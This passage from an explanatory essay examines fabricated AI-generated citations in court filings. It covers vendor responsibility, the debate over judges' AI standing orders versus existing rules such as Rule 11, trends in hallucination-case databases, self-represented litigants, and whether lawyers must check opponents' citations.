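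Embry and Melissa Rogozinski, who runs a marketing firm, added an argument about time in their December 2025 Above the Law column *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. They imagined an AI system that instantly completes a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours, but returns about 25 citations that could take eight hours or more to check. The numbers are invented, and checking may often be faster. But where they are roughly right, a lawyer can get most of the time savings a vendor promises only by not checking the citations.

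Experiments give the critics some support. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, from May 2026, describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses and then had them use it under time limits. Students warned about false summaries of academic sources checked the summaries more often. A warning about mathematics had no significant effect, partly because some students trusted ChatGPT with numbers and some felt short of time. In another experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, cash rewards for correct answers made people less likely to accept faulty AI advice, but many still accepted it.

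Fines give lawyers a similar incentive, so these results suggest that sanctions will reduce fabricated citations but not end them. The effect on lawyers could be larger, because they could lose their licenses and the participants could not. The research still undercuts Ambrogi's assumption that someone who knows about the risk will act on it.

The counterargument is that a known risk of error makes checking more necessary. LLRX's *It's Not the AI. It's the Lawyer* argues that lawyers in these cases had the duty and the means to verify citations, and chose not to. According to AEI, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit similarly found in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* in February 2026 that news stories, courses and judges' warnings had left lawyers no excuse for ignorance.

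This reply is a sound answer to a lawyer who wants to avoid a sanction, because the client and the judge rely on the lawyer's signature and cannot see how busy the lawyer was. A lawyer who has no time to check 25 citations can file a brief with ten. But the reply does not resolve Embry's question. Embry already accepted the duty to check citations and was asking why lawyers keep neglecting it.

### The 2026 dispute over blaming vendors

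In 2026 Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reported that lawyers were increasingly naming the legal AI products they held responsible for errors. Doug Austin, who writes the blog eDiscovery Today, called such blame "just silly" in *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI Technology Vendors for Hallucinations*. He blamed the lawyers who fail to check, and quoted Daniel Linna of Northwestern University's law school, who said that the errors "say a lot more about the lawyer than the platform".

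Austin's position is close to Ambrogi's and has the same weakness. He also wrote that hallucinations will never disappear as long as language models work by predicting probable text. That is a good reason for lawyers to check citations, but he is also conceding that the products have a lasting flaw.

Court records cannot show how much of the problem comes from legal products. Charlotin told Law360 that only about 10 percent of the entries in his database name the tool. ChatGPT appears most often, which he attributes to people without lawyers, and he suspects that lawyers are less willing to name a legal product. The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also found that mainstream chatbots, especially ChatGPT, were the most common source. These counts look somewhat favorable to legal vendors, but nobody can turn them into error rates without knowing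 how many people use each product.

AI vendors stand to benefit from Ambrogi's conclusion. Thomson Reuters has told lawyers that checking every citation is their duty, "just as it has always been". The advice is correct, and it also makes customers responsible for the company's errors.

A vendor's share of the blame depends largely on what it led the lawyer to believe. Markus Brinsa's August 2026 blog post, *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes fake citations in eight filings by State Farm's outside lawyers. The lawyer who had used the AI said she thought the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself. She was wrong on both points. The vendor contributed to the error if its staff or interface gave her that impression, but if she merely assumed it, the mistake was hers alone. In either case, she could have looked up the cases in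 Westlaw.

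## Whether existing rules are enough

A judge can punish whoever signed a bad filing, but usually can't punish the company that sold the software. In early 2024 Ambrogi told David Lat, a lawyer and legal commentator, that courts already had the rules they needed to deal with such filings. Lat's column first ran in Bloomberg Law as *AI Use in Law Practice Needs Common Sense, Not More Court Rules*, and he reprinted it with footnotes in *New Court Rules For AI*. He wrote the column after Chief Justice John Roberts's year-end report for 2023, while the Fifth Circuit appeals court was still considering an AI rule.

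Ambrogi called AI-specific rules redundant because Rule 11, similar state rules and the rules of professional conduct already make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He saw no difference between drafting with AI and using an associate's draft or editing software. If the filing contains fictitious citations, he argued, "the fault is the lawyer's, not the technology's." He thought the sanctions up to then had shown that existing rules were "more than sufficient" for such cases. If courts did make new rules, he wanted them to be uniform, and he complained of a "Babel-like" situation in which each court wrote its own.

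In a footnote, Lat also credited Ambrogi with saying that the new rules "conflate technology with competence", but gave no source. The phrase does not appear in Ambrogi's own report on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court* (2023), which described the rule and took no side.

Comparing a chatbot to an associate helps show who is responsible for a filing, as *Smith v. Farwell* did, but it is less helpful for deciding how carefully to check the draft. An associate can explain where a case came from, can lose their license and very rarely makes up a decision. A partner who reviewed a chatbot's draft as lightly as a trusted colleague's would be taking a much larger risk.

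### What the standing orders required

A standing order is a judge's own rule for all cases before that judge. Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, issued the first one on AI on May 30, 2023, three days after The New York Times reported on *Mata*. Everyone appearing before him, with or without a lawyer, had to certify at the start either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check the AI's text against printed reports or traditional legal databases. Starr would strike the filings of anyone who did not file the certificate.

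Other judges followed within days, and *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023) describes how much their orders differed. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required filers to disclose any use of AI, not just generative AI, and to certify that every citation was accurate. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois wanted to know which tool filers had used and how. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade asked filers to identify the passages that AI had helped draft and to certify that they had not exposed confidential business information, a concern unrelated to invented cases.

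Ambrogi counted at least 14 federal trial courts with some kind of AI rule in November 2023. Two years later, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reported that hundreds of state and federal judges had issued or amended orders or guidance. Some of these only restate existing law. In May 2025, for example, Chief Judge Randy Crane of a federal court in Texas reminded filers of their duty to be accurate, according to *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*.

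### Arguments for and against the orders

Supporters think an extra certificate makes people check. In June 2023 a lawyer told The Texas Lawbook that Starr's order might get someone who was cutting corners "to pause and think". Judge Kang gave a different reason for his own standing order. Lawyers kept telling courts that they had not known AI could produce false information, he said in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, and he wanted the order to teach lawyers and self-represented litigants about the risk.

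Lat and the people he interviewed objected to the cost as well as the duplication, since clients pay for the time lawyers spend complying. Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer and commentator, feared that such orders would "scare lawyers from using a powerful tool". Alex Su of the contract-software company Ironclad said that corporate clients were pressing their law firms to use AI while the firms heard mostly warnings from judges. Ironclad sells an AI product, as does the company of another critic Lat quoted, so both critics had a commercial interest in fewer restrictions.

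Disclosure rules also raise the question of what counts as AI. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* asks whether a lawyer must report using Grammarly, and whether naming tools and their uses could reveal how a lawyer privately prepared a case. It also questions the need to report research databases with AI features, arguing that they carried no risk of fake citations. Legal research tools have since produced errors, which weakens that argument.

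Most of these objections apply to disclosing AI use. A lawyer who has already read every cited case can certify that in one sentence, without deciding whether a spellchecker is AI or revealing any strategy. The added burden comes mainly from finding out what each judge wants, and a uniform rule would remove much of it. A certificate that repeats Rule 11 imposes no new duty, but it could still remind a hurried lawyer of the existing one.

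The Fifth Circuit sided with Ambrogi. It had proposed a rule requiring filers to certify that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed its output for accuracy. Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* describes lawyers' comments as split, with some calling the rule unnecessary and others wanting a stricter one. In June 2024, the court announced in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* that it would not adopt a special rule "at this time". The judges wrote that existing rules already required careful checking and that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

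Florida has since amended its court rules rather than rely on the existing ones, but with the uniformity Ambrogi wanted. As UNC Law Library noted, the amended rules require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That wording covers a case copied from an old brief as well as one invented by a chatbot.

### What the case count can show

Ambrogi told Lat that sanctions had already proved the existing rules sufficient. The sanctions showed that judges could punish lawyers for fake citations, but it is harder to tell whether the rules also prevent such citations. Most people who try to find out use Damien Charlotin's database.

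The database held 486 cases in October 2025 and 1,333 in April 2026. Robert (2026) gave the total as 2,334 on November 23, 2026, in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count all fake citations, so the database omits invented cases that nobody notices or that a judge ignores without comment.

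The number of cases per quarter is more informative than the running total, which can only rise and also grows when Charlotin finds older decisions. In 2026 the quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 and then to 376. By late November he had logged 117 cases in the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Late additions will probably raise the most recent figures, and courts often rule months after the filing, so the decline may partly reflect how people behaved earlier in the year.

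Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI. If he is right, neither sanctions nor standing orders caused most of it. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with Ambrogi's view that the lawyer is at fault, not the AI, because if better software reduced the errors, worse software almost certainly helped cause them.

Charlotin also told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". A rough calculation in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, supports him. It compares more than 955 American entries with about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. But many lawsuits end without a brief that cites case law, and the calculation leaves out fake citations that went unnoticed. Nobody knows what share of legal briefs contain fake citations.

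The trend among American lawyers looks worse for Ambrogi's view. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), also from a vendor, counted 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Rule 11 and lawyers' professional duties were in force the whole time. Lawyers used AI far more by the end of that period, so the counts might have been even higher without sanctions, but the existing rules did not keep the problem small.

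Repeat offenders are more direct evidence that a warning can fail. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite another made-up case and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence," as one justice put it.

### Whether standing orders worked better

Fake citations have also appeared in courtrooms with standing orders on AI. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these rules, lists *Peak v. Maraj-Petty*, a case in the federal court in Manhattan. The judge, Vernon Broderick, requires parties to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified what it drafted. In November 2025 he found two hallucinated quotations in a letter from a self-represented plaintiff and reminded him of the rule.

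One violation does not show that a rule is useless. Legaltech News' *Why Aren't Judicial Standing Orders Preventing Fake AI Case Citations?* (2025) says the orders fail to prevent fake citations because they are often too ambiguous and broad. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn thinks some failures would remain even with a certificate in every case and compulsory training, and predicts in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that some lawyers will certify that they know AI is unreliable and then file its fabrications anyway.

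A fair test of standing orders on AI would compare the share of briefs with fake citations before and after a court issued one, and make the same comparison in similar courts that didn't. Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate those shares. Comparing case counts could mislead, because judges who have issued an AI order may look harder for fake citations and write about them more often. The evidence shows that standing orders don't eliminate fake citations, but it doesn't show whether they reduce them.

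Pfefferkorn's figures suggest that reminders might do the most good at small firms. She examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025, and found that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers at these firms often have nobody to check their work. But large firms have made the same mistake, including Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, which had AI hallucinations in a court filing in April 2026.

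### LNU v. Blanche

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of June 3, 2026 is the best recent example of what judges can do without a special AI rule. The court suspended two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, who had represented a family seeking asylum. Besides the fake citations, their briefs contained what the court's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) calls "gross misrepresentations of real cases". According to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the lawyers repeatedly denied that AI was involved.

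They also admitted that they had not vetted the citations from unlicensed brief writers, which the judges called an "extraordinary confession" (Varona, 2026, *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*). The judges suspended them for six months. The lawyers' conduct did not harm the family, because the judges had granted the family's petition the previous November.

The case fits Ambrogi's argument closely. Even if the lawyers had been right that no AI was involved, they would still have filed unchecked citations. But the judges did treat AI as relevant to the remedy. According to the forum post *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs* (adversecounsel, 2026), they also required every lawyer at the firm, for two years, to state under penalty of perjury whether a filing involved generative AI, name the tool and certify that the signing lawyer verified the citations.

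That is very close to a standing order, except that it applies only to a firm that has already broken the rules. It avoids most of the burden Lat complained about, because careful lawyers at other firms have nothing extra to file. But it comes too late to prevent a first offense.

Five days later, a federal judge in Mississippi also relied on ordinary powers. According to Steptoe, both sides in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had filed AI-invented citations in a dispute over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock took all four lawyers off the case and imposed a two-year ban from her district on the two who were from out of state.

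### People without lawyers

Ambrogi told Lat that in every case so far the fault lay with either a lawyer who had not checked or "a self-represented litigant who did not know better". He then called all of it "simply bad lawyering", but that description does not fit someone who is not a lawyer. Rule 11 covers self-represented litigants, but they have no license to lose, no training in legal research and no duty of technology competence.

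Self-represented litigants are also the larger group. In Pfefferkorn's October 2025 download of the database, they appeared in 160 American cases, compared with the 114 she analyzed that involved lawyers. A year later, Vaquill found that 587 of about 1,492 American entries (39 percent) involved a lawyer, and nearly all the rest involved people representing themselves. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, attributes most of the decisions worldwide to self-represented litigants and more than 800 to licensed lawyers.

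*Kruse v. Karlen*, the Missouri case in Ambrogi's February 2024 post, shows how severely courts can penalize a litigant without a lawyer under existing rules. Jonathan Karlen represented himself on appeal, and only two of the 24 cases cited in his brief were genuine. He said he had paid an online consultant to prepare the brief, believing the consultant was a lawyer licensed in California, and had not known that the consultant would use AI. The Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's legal fees, five times the fine a Massachusetts judge had imposed on a practicing lawyer the day before.

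Courts are often gentler than that. In many of Charlotin's entries from spring 2025, self-represented litigants received only a warning. But leniency can leave the other side uncompensated for the work of responding. In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, a British Columbia tribunal said a business owner had wasted time trying to understand a self-represented opponent's AI-written argument. It ordered the opponent to pay 500 Canadian dollars because she had been reckless about the argument's accuracy, though she had not known the cases were fake. In August 2026, a California appeals court also made a self-represented couple pay their opponents' legal fees on appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

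The case for a standing order is stronger for people who represent themselves than for lawyers. A judge's notice isn't redundant for someone who has never heard of Rule 11 and may learn from it that chatbots invent cases. Critics reasonably worry that requiring a certificate adds another hurdle for people who can't afford a lawyer. A plain warning with a link to a free checking tool would be a smaller hurdle. Hicks describes such a tool on CourtListener, which looks up one citation at a time. The user must still read the case, which is much harder without legal training.

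### Checking the other side's citations

In September 2025 Ambrogi considered whether a lawyer's duty to check citations extends to an opponent's papers. The California Court of Appeal had just decided *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and other tools to "enhance" his briefs. The judges found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. They fined him $10,000 but refused to award fees to the opposing lawyers, who had not alerted the court and apparently had not noticed the problem until the judges raised it.

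Ambrogi (2025), in *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases*, wrote that this might be the first ruling to touch on the question. He pointed out that checking an opponent's citations was good lawyering long before AI, because even a real case may not support the point it is cited for. But he saw signs in the ruling of "an evolving standard of professional competence", and guessed that courts would increasingly expect "heightened vigilance" from everyone.

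His guess has held up well. Federal judges in Texas and Mississippi told lawyers that they could have flagged their opponents' fake citations and should do so in future. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, appeals judges rebuked two lawyers at a hearing for saying nothing about another party's false authorities. One of the lawyers said she had concentrated on a different issue. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes an April 2026 ruling that denied fees to a defendant whose reply had not mentioned the invented cases.

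Judges have mostly gone no further than criticizing lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations and denying them fees. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) concludes that the rulings impose no formal duty to check an opponent's citations, and that Rule 11 does not seem to apply unless the lawyer repeats the fake cases in a signed paper. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own papers are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope" (*More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*).

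The rules that Ambrogi had called more than sufficient leave a gap. Rule 11 makes lawyers vouch for the filings they sign, but judges now also want them to catch fake citations in their opponents' filings. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh wrote that he had at first seen little reason to track down every minor citation. Even with software, a lawyer must examine each supposed error and rule out a typing mistake, at the client's expense. Volokh still doubts that missing a fake will lead to sanctions, but he now advises lawyers with access to Westlaw's checking tool to run it on their opponents' filings.

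A California dispute over shared custody of a dog shows what can happen when nobody checks citations. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer did not notice and later put them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. In March 2026 an appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on the cases, but held that the man appealing had forfeited the point because his lawyer had drafted the order without verifying the citations.
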